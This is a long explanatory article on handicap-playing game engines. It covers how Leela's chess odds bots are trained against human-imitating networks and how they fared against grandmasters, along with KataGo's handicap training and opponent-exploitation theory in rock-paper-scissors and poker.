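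The developers don't appear to have announced such a search in 2026, so the changes from late 2025 are the latest they have described in public. In March, Leela Chess Zero reported that a group separate from the main Leela project was still working on the odds bots. Kaufman was choosing the networks, updating the opening book and tuning the settings by hand. *Lc0 Status Update* (Jung, 2026), an April report on the main engine, lists improvements to its search but none to search-contempt or odds play.

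The bots are also still tuned for one typical opponent at each handicap. According to Leela Chess Zero, this is an opponent strong enough to score 50 per cent at the given odds. If the opening goes badly for Leela, its expected score falls below a draw, so it often allows the opponent to repeat moves. Players in the 2026 queen-for-knight challenge also noticed this and found draws fairly easy to get. Strong players tend to play on, but weaker ones, who are the most likely to go wrong if the game continues, accept the draw.

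## Training bots against simulated humans

Training an odds network changes the network's estimates themselves, whereas contempt and search-contempt change how Leela uses them. Developers have Leela play many thousands of games with a piece missing against a program that imitates people, then retrain the network on those games.

### How developers make an odds network

Kaufman and Kolby Mcgowan described the procedure in December 2025:

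1. Start from an existing strong Leela network.
2. Have Leela play 100,000 to 500,000 games with a piece missing against a human-like network that has all its pieces.
3. Never swap sides, so that the human-like network always has the extra piece.
4. Retrain the Leela network on these games.

Mcgowan used to generate about 100,000 games for a network and now generates 400,000 or more. Kaufman says starting from scratch would take millions of games, though it might eventually produce a stronger network. The first simulated opponents were ready-made networks such as Maia 1900, which imitates Lichess players rated around 1900. Members of the group later trained their own.

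Ordinary self-play trains the value output to rate nearly every position without a queen as lost. In the odds games, the opponent makes human mistakes and the results vary. If 1,000 training games pass through similar positions and Leela wins 450, draws 100 and loses 450, the value that best fits these results is 0. If another move leads to positions from which Leela wins 350, draws 100 and loses 550, the best fit is −0.2. Both positions may have a minimax value of −1, but the network can now give a higher value to the one that offers better chances.

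Leela's evaluations are based on an opponent who would score 50 per cent at the given odds, so the queen-odds network in effect rates its starting position as equal, although the position is hopeless against perfect play.

The strength of the simulated opponent therefore matters. If it were so weak that Leela won almost every game, nearly all positions would have a value close to +1, and the network would again rank moves poorly. Pachi's imaginary points in Go served a similar purpose by keeping the share of simulated wins near one half.

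For the side missing a piece, the policy output learns which moves work in odds games, and for the other side it learns how the simulated human replies. Mcgowan explains that the search can then look for moves that humans are likely to miss. This also helps search-contempt, because the visits it stores largely follow the policy.

Because the players never swap sides, the network learns odds play only for White. When the bot plays Black, Leela Chess Zero uses a special version of the program that swaps the colours before the network evaluates a position.

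It is less clear how well a network trained on one handicap plays with others. At first, all four featured bots used a network trained on knight odds, according to Marcogio9's November 2024 announcement. The queen-odds bot got its own network later that month. A year later, a single network still handled knight, bishop and rook odds, and no newer one had beaten it. But Kaufman found that Leela did much better without its queen than without both rooks, although his own piece values make the two handicaps about equal. Leela had no network trained specifically to play without two rooks, and Kaufman thought that one might close the gap.

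In December 2025, the queen-odds bot switched to a network based on a larger Leela model, which had gained about 50 rating points against other bots. Kaufman thought early results against people showed a similar gain, but a player with about 1,400 games against the bot hadn't noticed any. Because the developers use simulated people for testing as well as training, a network could learn to exploit faults in Maia that people don't share, and this would look like progress in the tests.

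### KataGo's training against a weaker copy of itself

The Go program KataGo prepares for handicap games without simulating people. In *KataGo new run*, its main developer, lightvector, describes a small share of self-play games in which one side may search up to eight times as much as the other. The side that searches less receives either handicap stones or extra points.

Both sides use the same network, which has an extra input showing whether it is playing the stronger or the weaker side. In the training games, the stronger side wins more often than the position alone would suggest, and the difference is larger in complicated positions than in simple ones. From these results, the network learns to play aggressively as the stronger side and solidly as the weaker one.

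In a real handicap game, KataGo searches as usual but labels White as the stronger player and Black as the weaker one. The network then predicts how the game would end between two such players. In training, the weaker side never makes bad moves on purpose, and even with little search it plays better than strong amateurs.

Earlier versions of KataGo began handicap games by invading all four corners at the 3-3 point, three lines in from each edge. The training ended this habit in handicap games, though KataGo still often played the invasion in even ones. lightvector guessed that the invasion settles the corners too early and makes the game too easy for a weaker opponent.

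lightvector sees an advantage in using one network for both sides. If the stronger side finds a trick that works too well, the weaker side learns it too and starts to avoid it. What survives is a general way of using a search advantage, which is less likely to depend on the faults of one opponent. Maia, in contrast, doesn't learn during Leela's training games. A trap that works against it keeps working, and the odds network learns to set it.

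The drawback is that KataGo doesn't learn which mistakes humans commonly make, although positions that are difficult for a copy of KataGo with less search are often difficult for weaker humans too. lightvector considers KataGo's handicap play too "honest" and has the impression, without data to support it, that top amateurs and professionals would do better than KataGo when giving more than six stones to much weaker players. To build a program that beats humans at high handicaps, lightvector would start by modelling human play from the millions of games available online.

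A network that could serve this purpose appeared in July 2024. According to KataGo's *Extra Networks*, it predicts the moves of players of different ranks and periods, and users can set it to predict how people play in handicap games. Later research has mostly used it to study players. *Policies of Multiple Skill Levels for Better Strength Estimation in Games* (2025) used its predictions for different ranks to help estimate a player's strength. The games came from eleven groups between 5 kyu, a middling amateur level, and 9 dan, the top amateur rank on the server. A handicap program could use such an estimate to choose the right opponent model.

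Carlson combined the same network with KataGo's search to predict moves. The search improved predictions of professionals' moves but made almost no difference for amateurs' moves. A bot that gives amateurs many stones might therefore predict their replies from the network alone, which would save a lot of computation. Nobody appears to have published a handicap bot built on the network.

### Strong agents with weak partners and opponents

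*Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young et al., 2024) tested whether chess programs can learn to make use of weaker players' habits. In the main experiment, each team paired a strong program with a copy of Maia 1100. A coin toss before each move decided which teammate would play, and the two couldn't consult. The strong program therefore had to leave positions its partner could handle while making play difficult for the opposing Maia.

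The opposing team's strong member was a small version of Leela that examined 1,500 nodes per move, which the researchers put at about 3050 Elo. They built three programs to replace Leela on the first team:

- The tree agent is Maia with a Monte Carlo tree search, so it examines positions using Maia's own policy and values.
- The expector takes five candidate moves and looks two half-moves ahead. It considers the four possible results of the next two coin tosses, predicts what each player would do, and chooses the move with the best average winning chance.
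- The attuned agent is Leela retrained on 10,000 games between teams of Leela and Maia, which makes it the closest of the three to an odds network.

The table shows the agents' scores. To measure each agent's effect on the opposing Maia, the last column compares that Maia's errors after the agent's moves with its errors after moves by the agent's partner, in percentage points of winning chance.

| Agent | Score in team games | Score alone against Leela | Extra error by the opposing Maia |
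|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 56.5% | 0.5% | 0.54 |
| Expector | 66.5% | 14.0% | 1.38 |
| Attuned | 55.0% | 12.5% | 0.25 |

All three beat Leela's team, although Leela beat each of them easily in ordinary chess. Being weaker and more like Maia doesn't explain this, since a team of two Maias scored only 7.5 per cent. Leela itself caused no extra errors by this measure. In the expector's games, its own moves gave up 0.21 points more than Leela's, but its partner's moves gave up 0.84 points less than the opposing Maia's.

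Some of the benefit came from helping a partner, which a player in an odds game doesn't have. To separate this from the benefit of causing opponents' errors, the researchers made one version of the expector that only tried to cause errors and another that only tried to help. The first scored 62.5 per cent and the second 57 per cent, so causing errors was enough to beat Leela's team comfortably.

The agents didn't all cause errors in the same way. In the same positions, Maia made clearly larger errors after the expector's moves than after Leela's. The attuned agent had almost no advantage over Leela in this comparison. In positions that Leela's team had reached, Maia lost an average of 3.95 points after the attuned agent's moves and 3.87 after Leela's. In positions that the attuned agent's team had reached, the figures were 4.46 and 4.33. Maia lost more in the second set of positions whichever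 program moved, so the attuned agent seems to have caused errors mainly by steering the game towards difficult positions. An odds network may have the same long-term effect, while search-contempt finds immediate traps.

Another experiment supports the Leela developers' decision to teach one network both roles. The researchers expected that training the attuned agent to copy Maia's moves as well as Leela's would weaken it, so they trained a version on Leela's moves alone. This version was much stronger in ordinary chess, but it scored about 52 per cent in team games, compared with 55 for the original, even with four times as many training games. The researchers suspect that learning Maia's moves helped the original because its search could then partly follow them.

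The agents did worse with players they hadn't been designed for. When Maia 1900 replaced Maia 1100 on both teams, the expector's score fell from 66.5 to 53 per cent and the tree agent's from 56.5 to 41.5. Agents designed for Maia 1900 still scored between 51 and 55 per cent with Maia 1100, so it was safer to overestimate the weaker players than to underestimate them. Hamade and colleagues suggest an agent designed for weak players takes more risks, which backfire when a better player spots them. These games started level, though, and a side that has given up its queen has less to lose from a failed trap.

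A change of style lowered the agents' scores more than a change of strength. When a weakened Stockfish of about the same strength replaced the Maias, both the expector and the attuned agent fell to 44 per cent. An expector designed for the weakened Stockfish scored 55 per cent with it, so Stockfish's mistakes were also predictable but differed from the Maias'. The general Maia model did work for networks that each copied one Lichess player. With 23 of these networks, the expector had a median score of 53.3 per cent and was clearly ahead with 18.

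These results favour training odds bots against human-like opponents, since an artificially weakened engine, even at the right strength, would teach them to exploit mistakes that people don't tend to make. But the experiment included only programs, and Maia's errors may differ from those of a person playing with an extra queen.

### How the odds bots play

A candidate master who plays on Lichess as ArnieChipmunk describes a typical opening against LeelaQueenOdds in *How I Managed to Finally Beat LeelaKnightOdds With Black*. Leela is Black and starts without its queen:

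1.e4 Nc6 2.d4 f6 3.d5 Nd8

White's last pawn move attacks the knight on c6. Leela retreats it to d8, its missing queen's starting square. Moving it to e5, in the centre, would be more active, but White could then offer to exchange it by developing a knight to f3. White now has more space as well as an extra queen, and in ordinary chess Black's moves would look absurd. But Leela still has all its knights, bishops and rooks, and White has to find a plan in a position that no opening book covers.

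The bot will also turn down material to avoid an exchange. In a thread where Kaufman answered players' questions, a frequent opponent wrote that people can safely let the queen-odds bot take a rook for a bishop because it usually declines. That trade would win two points by the piece values taught to beginners, but leave Leela with one piece fewer. The same player found that the bot chose the most complicated move available, especially when the human was short of time.

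Leela doesn't avoid every exchange, however. In *GM David Navara*, Sadler (2024) annotates a blitz game at knight odds in which Leela trades a pair of bishops early, then allows the exchange of another bishop for a well-placed black knight. Both decisions leave Black with inactive pieces, which Leela's pawns gradually hem in. Black hopes to free the position by giving back the extra knight for a pawn, but Leela castles instead of taking the knight. A quiet king move later traps a black rook, and Black resigns on move 37.

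Leela was already using contempt in that game, months before the first odds networks, so the training can't be the only source of the style. Contempt favoured complicated positions and pieces with room to move, and the odds networks made the bots better at finding them.

Leela's style also depends on the handicap. At knight odds, it plays mostly normal openings, according to ArnieChipmunk's *Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy*. This works well when the pawns block one another and the position stays closed, but is riskier in sharp openings where lines open quickly. In the queen-for-knight challenge, according to Leela Chess Zero, Leela often steered toward closed positions where the human could hardly make progress without giving back material. Kaufman finds games at two-knight odds more exciting because Leela takes more risks to win when it still has its queen.

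Some of the bad moves may just be mistakes. In an August 2025 game from Kaufman's discussion thread, LeelaQueenOdds put a bishop on a square where a pawn could take it on move 9. Its opponent was puzzled by the move, took the bishop, and won. Leela may have predicted that a human would go wrong in the complications that followed, or it may have missed the obvious reply because the simulated opponent's search was limited, but the moves alone don't show which.

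### Why longer games help the side that is behind

In the queen-for-knight challenge, players who beat Leela needed more than 70 moves on average. Suppose a player has a 1 per cent chance of making a decisive error on each move, and the risk on one move doesn't affect the next. The chance of getting through 70 moves without such an error is

0.99^70 ≈ 0.49

If a player has a 1 per cent chance of making a decisive error on each move, the chance of making at least one is about 51 per cent over 70 moves and 33 per cent over 40. Making the position harder has a similar effect to prolonging the game. If the risk per move rises to 2 per cent, the player is about as likely to avoid a decisive error for 35 moves as for 70 moves at 1 per cent.

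A player with an odds advantage often has to make more than one error to lose. In the Jerusalem games at rook odds, according to Leela Chess Zero, Leela typically reduced its deficit gradually until a serious error made the game close, and then won through further small errors. If Leela needs its opponent to make two errors, each with a 1 per cent chance per move, the chance of this happening is 6 per cent in 40 moves and 16 per cent in 70. The 30 extra moves multiply the chance by about 2.6, compared with about 1.5 when one error is enough. Longer games are therefore especially useful to Leela at large handicaps.

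The real risk also changes during a game. A player with three minutes for the whole game has an average of 4.5 seconds per move over 40 moves, but only 2.6 over 70. An extra second after each move raises the second figure to 3.6, which helps explain why Kaufman thought even this small increment made a great difference in the challenge. Slower games give players more time, but they still have to play very carefully to win. Everyone who won at rook odds in Jerusalem scored at least 97 per cent on Lichess's accuracy measure, and some players lost with scores of 90 to 92 per cent.

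Extra moves help only if the opponent can still go wrong. In a one-minute game at rook odds in April 2025, the pawns locked completely, and the human player, who had White, stopped trying to win. From move 24 onwards, White moved the king back and forth between two neighbouring squares on every move but one. Leela moved its pieces around behind its own pawns without finding a way through, and the game ended in a draw after 86 moves.

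## How much of the bots' success comes from exploiting errors

An odds bot that gives up a knight or more can win only if its opponent makes mistakes. People make some of these mistakes against any strong engine, as titotal did at rook odds. They make others because the bot has steered the game towards positions that its opponent model predicts they will handle badly. A match score counts both kinds together, so estimating the opponent model's effect requires comparing the Leela bots with engines that had no model of human moves, and allowing for their other differences.

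### Komodo at knight odds

The best baseline is Komodo, an engine that Kaufman helped to develop before working on the Leela bots. In April 2020 it played six games, starting each a knight down, against Smerdon, who wrote *The Complete Chess Swindler*. Doggers reports in *Smerdon Beats Komodo 5-1 With Knight Odds* that Smerdon won 5–1, with 15 minutes plus ten seconds per move. Komodo's only win is weak evidence of how well it plays at a disadvantage, because Smerdon recalls in *Knight Slays Dragon* that he gave the extra piece back almost immediately in the opening and then lost badly from level material.

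That version of Komodo had no neural network, according to *Komodo vs GM Smerdon knight odds match* (Kaufman, 2020). Its successor, Komodo Dragon, used one to evaluate positions and played three more matches against grandmasters at the same handicap and time limit. Marcogio9 gives the combined result as 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses. Komodo Dragon lost one match 6–3 to Anthony Wirig, which Kaufman describes in *Komodo Dragon vs. GM Perelshteyn* (2021), and another 4–2 to Ben Finegold, whose games Kaufman posted in *Komodo Dragon vs GM Ben Finegold knight odds match* (2022).

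In 2024 Leela, using its first odds network, played 18 games against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, also at knight odds and 15+10. It won 14, drew 2 and lost 2. The table shows this match beside Komodo's and Leela's other main matches at knight odds, with results from the engine's side.

| Engine | Opponent | Opponent's time | Wins, draws, losses | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Komodo, 2020 | Smerdon | 15+10 | 1, 0, 5 | 17% |
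| Komodo Dragon, 2021–22 | three grandmasters | 15+10 | 3, 8, 10 | 33% |
| Leela with contempt, March 2024 | Navara | mostly 3+2 | 2, 2, 6 | 30% |
| Leela with odds network, 2024 | Lenderman | 15+10 | 14, 2, 2 | 83% |
| Leela with odds network, December 2024 | Liang | mostly 3+2 | 6, 7, 1 | 68% |
| Leela with odds network, January 2025 | Benjamin | 60+30 | 1, 5, 2 | 44% |
| Leela with odds network and search-contempt, May 2025 | Nakamura | 3+2 | 13, 2, 1 | 88% |

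Kaufman (2022), in *GM Lenderman vs Dragon, two pawns and move Rapid*, put Dragon's performance rating at knight odds in the low 2400s and gave Lenderman's FIDE rating as 2600. Leela's score of 83 per cent against Lenderman corresponds to a lead of 280 points, so Leela performed at about 2880, at least 450 points better than Dragon. Over eighteen games, the score has a random error of about 8 percentage points, so Leela's true lead could easily be 200 points or 400.

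### What else changed between Komodo and Leela

General playing strength probably explains little of the difference. Dragon used only about as much time as it would in a blitz game, because Kaufman had found in simulations that thinking longer didn't help an engine that was a knight down. Uri Blass, who later organised the Jerusalem tournament, objected that precise play becomes useful once the deficit has shrunk. Leela's developers eventually acted on a similar idea by letting the bots search more nodes in positions that were no longer lost.

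Faster hardware matters less for the Leela bots than it usually does in computer chess, because they stop at a fixed number of nodes. A better graphics card mainly makes them move sooner, though it can also lead the developers to raise the limit, as happened during a match against Joel Benjamin in January 2025. Benjamin won the first two games. After the first day, Kaufman raised the limit from 20,000 nodes to 30,000, and Leela won more of the remaining games than it lost. In *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025), Kaufman acknowledges that this may have been a coincidence.

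Both engines used opening books made for handicap games. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025), Kaufman chose Leela's openings partly by the odds network's preferences and partly by how well they had worked against people. Choosing openings by their results against people is a way of exploiting errors, although it does not require predicting individual moves.

Komodo's contempt setting also encoded assumptions about its opponent. The comparison therefore measures the combined effect of modeling people in more detail and all the other differences between the two engines.

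Which knight is removed also matters. Komodo alternated between starting without the b1 knight and without the g1 knight, as did Leela against Benjamin. Leela scored evenly without the g1 knight but struggled without the b1 knight. Against Hikaru Nakamura, Leela always started without the g1 knight, which may have made that match harder for him.

Dragon's matches and Lenderman's had the same handicap and the same thinking time for the human, and the Elo calculation allows for Lenderman's higher rating. Inexperience is also an unlikely explanation, because by 2022 Lenderman had more practice against Dragon at various odds than any grandmaster except Kaufman. But the match was unofficial and involved only one opponent, and the engine, network, search and openings were all different.

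### Before and after the odds network

Two of Leela's own matches allow a closer comparison. In March 2024 it used an ordinary network with contempt and lost 7–3 to the grandmaster David Navara. In December it used an odds network and beat Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost identical to Navara's, by 9.5–4.5. Its score rose from 30 to 68 per cent, which corresponds to about 280 rating points. Search-contempt can't have contributed, because the bots began using it only in February 2025.

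The random error in the difference between the two scores is about 15 percentage points, so the 38-point improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The opening book may have changed along with the network.

All of the improvement came in the 3+2 games, where Leela scored 1.5 out of 6 against Navara and 8 out of 10 against Liang. It scored 1.5 out of 4 in the other games of each match. Four games are too few to show that the odds network made no difference outside blitz, and the Lenderman match suggests that it did make a difference. Still, the result fits the idea that learning to expect human mistakes helps most when people have little time to avoid them.

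Later blitz results look more dramatic but are weaker evidence about the cause. The day after the Benjamin match, Fabiano Caruana, then second in the world rankings, lost 8.5–0.5 at 3+2. After the introduction of search-contempt, players from the world's top 50 scored 4 per cent in 80 games, and Nakamura lost 14–2, according to Kaufman's posts in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (2025). Scores this high leave little room to measure an improvement. If Leela's expected score is already 94 per cent, an extra 150 rating points raises it only to about 97.

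The bot's score against Nakamura may also be a little too high. He had meant to play three games, kept going because he wanted a second win, and resigned some lost positions early. Kaufman guessed that the score would have been closer to 13–3 if Nakamura had made a full effort. The Spectator Australia's *Man and machine* (2025) points out that scoring two points out of 16 against a top engine is an achievement even without odds.

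A larger handicap leaves more room to measure differences. Nakamura lost a rook-odds match to Leela 9.5–4.5, winning two and drawing five of the 14 games at 3+2, despite having White in eight. Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, says the bot had moved to a faster graphics card since the knight-odds match, but he expected only a modest benefit. Komodo's matches were at knight odds, so they provide no baseline for this result.

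### Online scores and the Jerusalem tournament

The bots have played most of their games online against people who chose to play them, and the scores from these games can be misleading. Sadler reports that before the Navara match, Leela with contempt had scored 92 per cent in 1,123 online games without its b1 knight, against opponents with an average rating of 2389. It then scored 30 per cent against Navara, a grandmaster playing a serious match.

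*Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a blog post that graphs results at many handicaps, suggests why online scores favour the bot. People who win consistently tend to stop or try a larger handicap, while people who lose often keep playing. Players also copy the bot's fast pace even when they have time to think longer. A reader of the post adds that people resign more readily because the games are unrated and the bot always accepts a rematch. The post's author guesses that ratings estimated from these games are a couple of hundred points too high.

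The Jerusalem tournament of November 2025 avoided most of these problems, which makes it the strictest test of the bots so far. The players competed in person at a chess club, with 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds per move. Prizes for wins and draws motivated them, and the setting prevented cheating. Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once on one graphics card. Even so, it scored 71 per cent at rook odds, which gave it the performance rating of 2321 mentioned earlier.

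Leela's performance rating of 2321 may understate its strength, because 12 of the 17 players at rook odds were between 12 and 23 years old, and the Leela Chess Zero project suspects that their official ratings were too low. But the format may have raised the rating. The two players who beat Leela at rook odds in the first round moved to knight odds for the second, so Leela didn't have to face them again at the larger handicap. If both had played and won a second game at rook odds, Leela's score would have fallen from 71 to 67 per cent and its performance rating to about 2290.

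Players needed 97 per cent accuracy to win at rook odds, so small mistakes could lose a large advantage. This doesn't show that Leela caused those mistakes, because no ordinary engine played the same people at the same handicap. If players needed just as much accuracy to beat an ordinary engine, that would suggest the opponent model added little in slow games, whereas if 90 per cent were enough, it would suggest the model added a great deal.

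### How much depends on the clock

Leela Chess Zero compared the Jerusalem games with 59 blitz games at rook odds against grandmasters in the world's top 50, mostly at 3+2. Leela won 39 of the blitz games, drew 11 and lost 9. Its opponents had an average rating of 2714, which gives a performance rating of 2909, nearly 600 points above the result in Jerusalem.

Leela moved quickly in both sets of games, so the difference comes mainly from people playing better with more time. If both of Leela's performance ratings held against a 2600-rated player, its expected score would be about 86 per cent in blitz and 17 per cent in classical games.

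Most of this difference would also appear in ordinary chess. Standard estimates put human blitz play around 500 points below classical play. Kaufman concludes that odds games widen that gap by about 100 points, but the evidence for this is weak. The random error in the difference between the two performance ratings is about 75 points. The opponents also varied greatly in strength. Against titled players alone, Leela's performance rating in Jerusalem was higher, at 2417, which reduces the difference to about 490, roughly the same as in ordinary chess.

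Results against two players with almost equal ratings give another estimate at knight odds. In January 2025 Benjamin, rated 2473, held Leela to 44 per cent at 60+30. During the same period Mario Villanueva, an International Master rated 2454, lost 169 of 177 games against the same bot and won two, mostly at 3+2. Leela's 97 per cent score against Villanueva implies a performance rating about 650 points higher than its score against Benjamin does. Motivation may explain some of the difference, because Benjamin was playing a public match and Villanueva a long series of casual games.

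Between November 2024 and late January 2025, LeelaQueenOdds scored 81 per cent as White at queen odds in one-minute games against players with Lichess bullet ratings above 3000. According to Kaufman, even the best players needed an extra second per move, or two minutes at the start instead of one, to score above 50 per cent. In July 2025 the bot beat Jaan Ehlvest, a former world number five, 3–1 in three-minute games. Kaufman reports that Ehlvest blamed the loss mainly on moving faster than necessary.

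The queen-for-knight challenge of early 2026 shows a similar effect. It offered $300 to the first strong titled player who could win more games than they lost over 30 consecutive blitz games. At 3+0 the bot scored over 86 per cent in the first 300 games, so Kaufman allowed an extra second per move. The bot's performance was over 100 points lower at 3+1, although the players' practice may explain part of this, since most of the slower games came later.

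Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster with a FIDE blitz rating above 2700, lost on the first day but eventually won the prize with a total score of 20–14. Felix Xie came next with 25–32, and nobody else came close to an even score. The bot had no network trained for this handicap, so it used one trained for rook odds. Whatever that network had learned about provoking errors evidently carried over to a different set of missing pieces.

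A challenge at double-knight odds opened on 21 March, with the time limit back at 3+0. To win, a player needed an overall plus score with at least ten wins. Leela Chess Zero's announcement gives only these terms and a forecast that winning would probably take a player of about Xiong's class. Kacper Drozdowski, an International Master who had scored only around 30 per cent at queen-for-knight odds, had already beaten the double-knight bot convincingly in test games at 3+1.

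Kaufman expects the queen-for-knight bot to perform several hundred points lower at long time limits. In *Queen for Knight challenge* (2026), he says players at these handicaps lose through a mixture of blundering tactically and being gradually outplayed. Some players blunder only after a series of difficult positions has used up most of their time, so the final mistake doesn't show what caused the loss. He adds that at full queen odds, a player usually has to make at least one fairly obvious blunder to lose.

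The time effect therefore confirms that the bots depend heavily on human error, but it can't show how many errors the bots' opponent models cause, because people who are short of time also blunder against engines that don't try to provoke errors.

### What share opponent modeling can claim

The Lenderman match suggests a gain of about 450 points over Dragon. Search-contempt came later and, by Joshi's estimate, added about 150 points against people, for a total of roughly 600. These figures come from different opponents and handicaps, so the total is only a rough guide.

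Search-contempt changes only how the search treats the opponent's replies, so its 150 points, about a quarter of the total, are the part most clearly due to opponent modeling. Joshi's test against a fixed opponent is evidence that the method has a substantial effect, but the estimate for human opponents is less certain.

The other 450 points are harder to assign. An odds network learns what people are likely to play, but it also learns to evaluate positions with missing pieces and to keep pieces on the board. Some of this would help against any opponent that makes mistakes. Kaufman argues that the side that is behind should avoid even exchanges against any opponent. He also says that when giving odds to traditional engines, the odds bots do better than normal engines do, though probably by a smaller margin than against networks trained on human games. If the bots' advantage came only from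 knowing human habits, it would disappear against traditional engines.

Improvements unrelated to odds play seem to have contributed little. Leela with an ordinary network and contempt performed at about 2540 against Navara, but mostly in blitz, where people play much worse than in the 15+10 games Dragon played. Allowing for the faster games, it was probably no better than Dragon. The large improvement came when the developers trained the network on odds games against a human-like opponent.

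About a quarter of the gain can therefore be attributed to opponent modeling with reasonable confidence, and the true share is probably well above that. It could be nearly all of the gain if the odds networks are strong mainly because they predict human replies, but no published result separates that knowledge from the rest of what they learned.

### A comparison that would settle it

A better test would train two odds networks from the same starting network, with the same missing pieces and the same number of games. The first would train against a network that imitates people, which is the developers' current method. The second would train against an artificially weakened engine that scores equally well at those odds but makes different mistakes. Both would learn to play without the missing pieces against an opponent that makes errors, but only the first would learn which errors people tend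 to make.

The experiment would also include Leela's ordinary network and run all three networks with and without search-contempt, giving six versions of the bot. Comparing the two odds networks would show how much knowing human mistakes helps, and comparing the ordinary network with the one trained against the weakened engine would show how much learning odds play in general helps. Each version would need its own node limit, tuned in advance, because a limit that suits search-contempt could make ordinary search look worse than it is.

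The opponents would have to be people, since Kaufman's experience with Komodo shows that testing against simulated players isn't enough. Komodo's Monte Carlo tree search mode did better than its standard mode against people in rapid games, but worse against "simulated humans". Kaufman chose the standard mode for the Finegold match, partly because of the simulations, and regretted it. He suspects that people examine fewer possibilities than the simulated players do.

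For each game, the server would pick one of the six versions at random without telling the player. This would spread strong players, weak players, and people who quit after winning evenly among the versions. All versions would use the same opening positions instead of a book chosen for one network. Half the games would be blitz and half much slower, to test whether the opponent model loses its value when people have time to think.

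If scores are near 50 per cent, about 550 games per version would usually be enough to detect a difference of 50 rating points. Testing all six versions at one time limit would take 3,300 games. The blitz games would be easy to arrange, since the bots had played more than a million games by December 2025. The slow games would take far more time and money, because each can last hours and strong players seldom agree to long games without a prize.

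## What exploitation risks and how opponents adapt

Relying on human mistakes can hurt an odds bot if its opponent plays better than the bot's model predicts or learns to avoid those mistakes. Most research on this risk concerns poker, where a strategy that wins heavily against one opponent may lose to many others.

### Exploitability in rock-paper-scissors

A strategy's exploitability is how much less than the value of the game it earns against an opponent who knows it and responds perfectly. In rock-paper-scissors, choosing each move with equal probability has an exploitability of 0. Always choosing paper has an exploitability of 1, because an opponent who knows this will choose scissors every time.

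The opponent in the first section played rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. A cautious player might play uniformly in 80 per cent of rounds and choose paper in the other 20 per cent. This gains an average of 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 a round against that opponent, but loses an average of 0.20 a round if the opponent switches to playing only scissors. The player comes out ahead on average only if the opponent keeps to the original mix in more than four rounds out of five.

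This mix isn't the best use of the risk, because it plays paper more often by reducing rock and scissors equally. The table compares it with other strategies.

| Strategy | Rock / paper / scissors | Gain per round | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 33 / 33 / 33% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% extra paper | 27 / 47 / 27% | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Extra paper taken only from scissors | 33 / 43 / 23% | 0.05 | 0.10 |
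| No scissors | 33 / 67 / 0% | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Always paper | 0 / 100 / 0% | 0.25 | 1 |

A player who plays more paper by cutting back only on scissors, rather than on both scissors and rock, takes half the risk for the same gain, because rock still protects against a switch to scissors. Giving up scissors altogether gives two-thirds of the largest possible gain with a third of the largest risk.

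Real habits are usually weaker than this opponent's. *Rock Paper Scissors is not solved, in practice*, a programmer's account of writing bots for the game, puts the share of people who open with rock at 35 per cent. If the rest split evenly between paper and scissors, always opening with paper gains only 0.025 on average in that round.

### Restricted Nash response

A large game has too many strategies to list and compare. In *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) found a practical method for two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. They first tested full exploitation by modeling each of seven poker programs from observed hands, usually five million per program, and calculating a best response to each model. Each response beat the program it targeted but usually lost to the others.

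Even a slight change in the opponent reduced the gain. Two of the programs came from the same method and differed only in how long their developers had run it. The best response to one won 75 thousandths of a small bet per hand against the other, while the best response to that other program won 106 against it.

A restricted Nash response allows for doubt about the model. The program computes an equilibrium of a modified game in which the opponent must follow the model with probability p and is otherwise free to play anything. It then plays its own strategy from that equilibrium. With p = 0 this is ordinary equilibrium play, and with p = 1 it is a best response to the model. Against the opponent who favours rock, the method gives uniform play when p is below two-thirds, the strategy without scissors when p is between two-thirds and eight-ninths, and always paper when p is higher.

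Johanson and colleagues proved that no other strategy earns more against the model without being more exploitable. In the modified game, the opponent follows the model with probability p and otherwise does whatever hurts the program most. The program's average is therefore p times its result against the model, plus (1 − p) times its worst result. If another strategy did better against the model and its worst result was no lower, its average would be higher, and the program would have chosen it.

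The researchers set p so that each response had an exploitability of about 100 thousandths of a small bet per hand. The table shows the results for A60, a program with very large weaknesses that was a failed early attempt at exploitative play. For comparison, a player who folds every hand loses 750 thousandths of a small bet per hand.

| Strategy | Against A60 | Average against eight programs | Worst result |
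|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to A60 | +2170 | −142 | −701 |
| Restricted response to A60 | +582 | +78 | −45 |
| Near-equilibrium play | +93 | +56 | 0 |

The restricted response won about six times as much against A60 as near-equilibrium play did, without large losses elsewhere. But its better average came entirely from A60. Against the other seven programs, it averaged about 7, compared with about 51 for near-equilibrium play, so it only partly protected against a wrong model.

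A player seldom has a model of the exact opponent they will meet. To test play in this situation, the researchers made an adaptive program that switched between four counter-strategies based on its results, and matched it against two competition programs that none of the four targeted. The adaptive program won more than near-equilibrium play did when its counter-strategies were restricted responses, but it did poorly when they were best responses.

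### Safe exploitation

A restricted response limits the possible loss but still allows one. Jeary and Turrini (2023) recount in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* that Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm at first conjectured that no program could exploit an opponent without risking the value of the game, then disproved this in 2015.

Their method relies on gifts, which are mistakes that give the program more than the value of the game even if it sticks to a suitable equilibrium strategy. Folding an unbeatable hand is a gift. The program keeps a running total of gifts and uses an exploitative strategy only if that strategy's exploitability is no greater than the total. If it has gained 0.3 chips in gifts, it may play a strategy with an exploitability of 0.2, but not yet one with an exploitability of 0.5. At worst, the program gives back what the opponent has already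 given it. To avoid mistaking good luck for a gift, it counts only the minimum that the opponent's observed play could have given away.

Rock-paper-scissors has no gifts, because every option averages 0 against uniformly random play. Exploiting a player who keeps choosing rock therefore always carries risk. In chess, a blunder that changes the minimax value is a gift.

Exact equilibrium strategies are impractical to compute for large games such as no-limit hold'em. Jeary and Turrini therefore replace the value of the game with the worst-case result of the approximate strategy the program starts from. The program can then exploit its opponent while guaranteeing that it won't do worse than that strategy's worst case.

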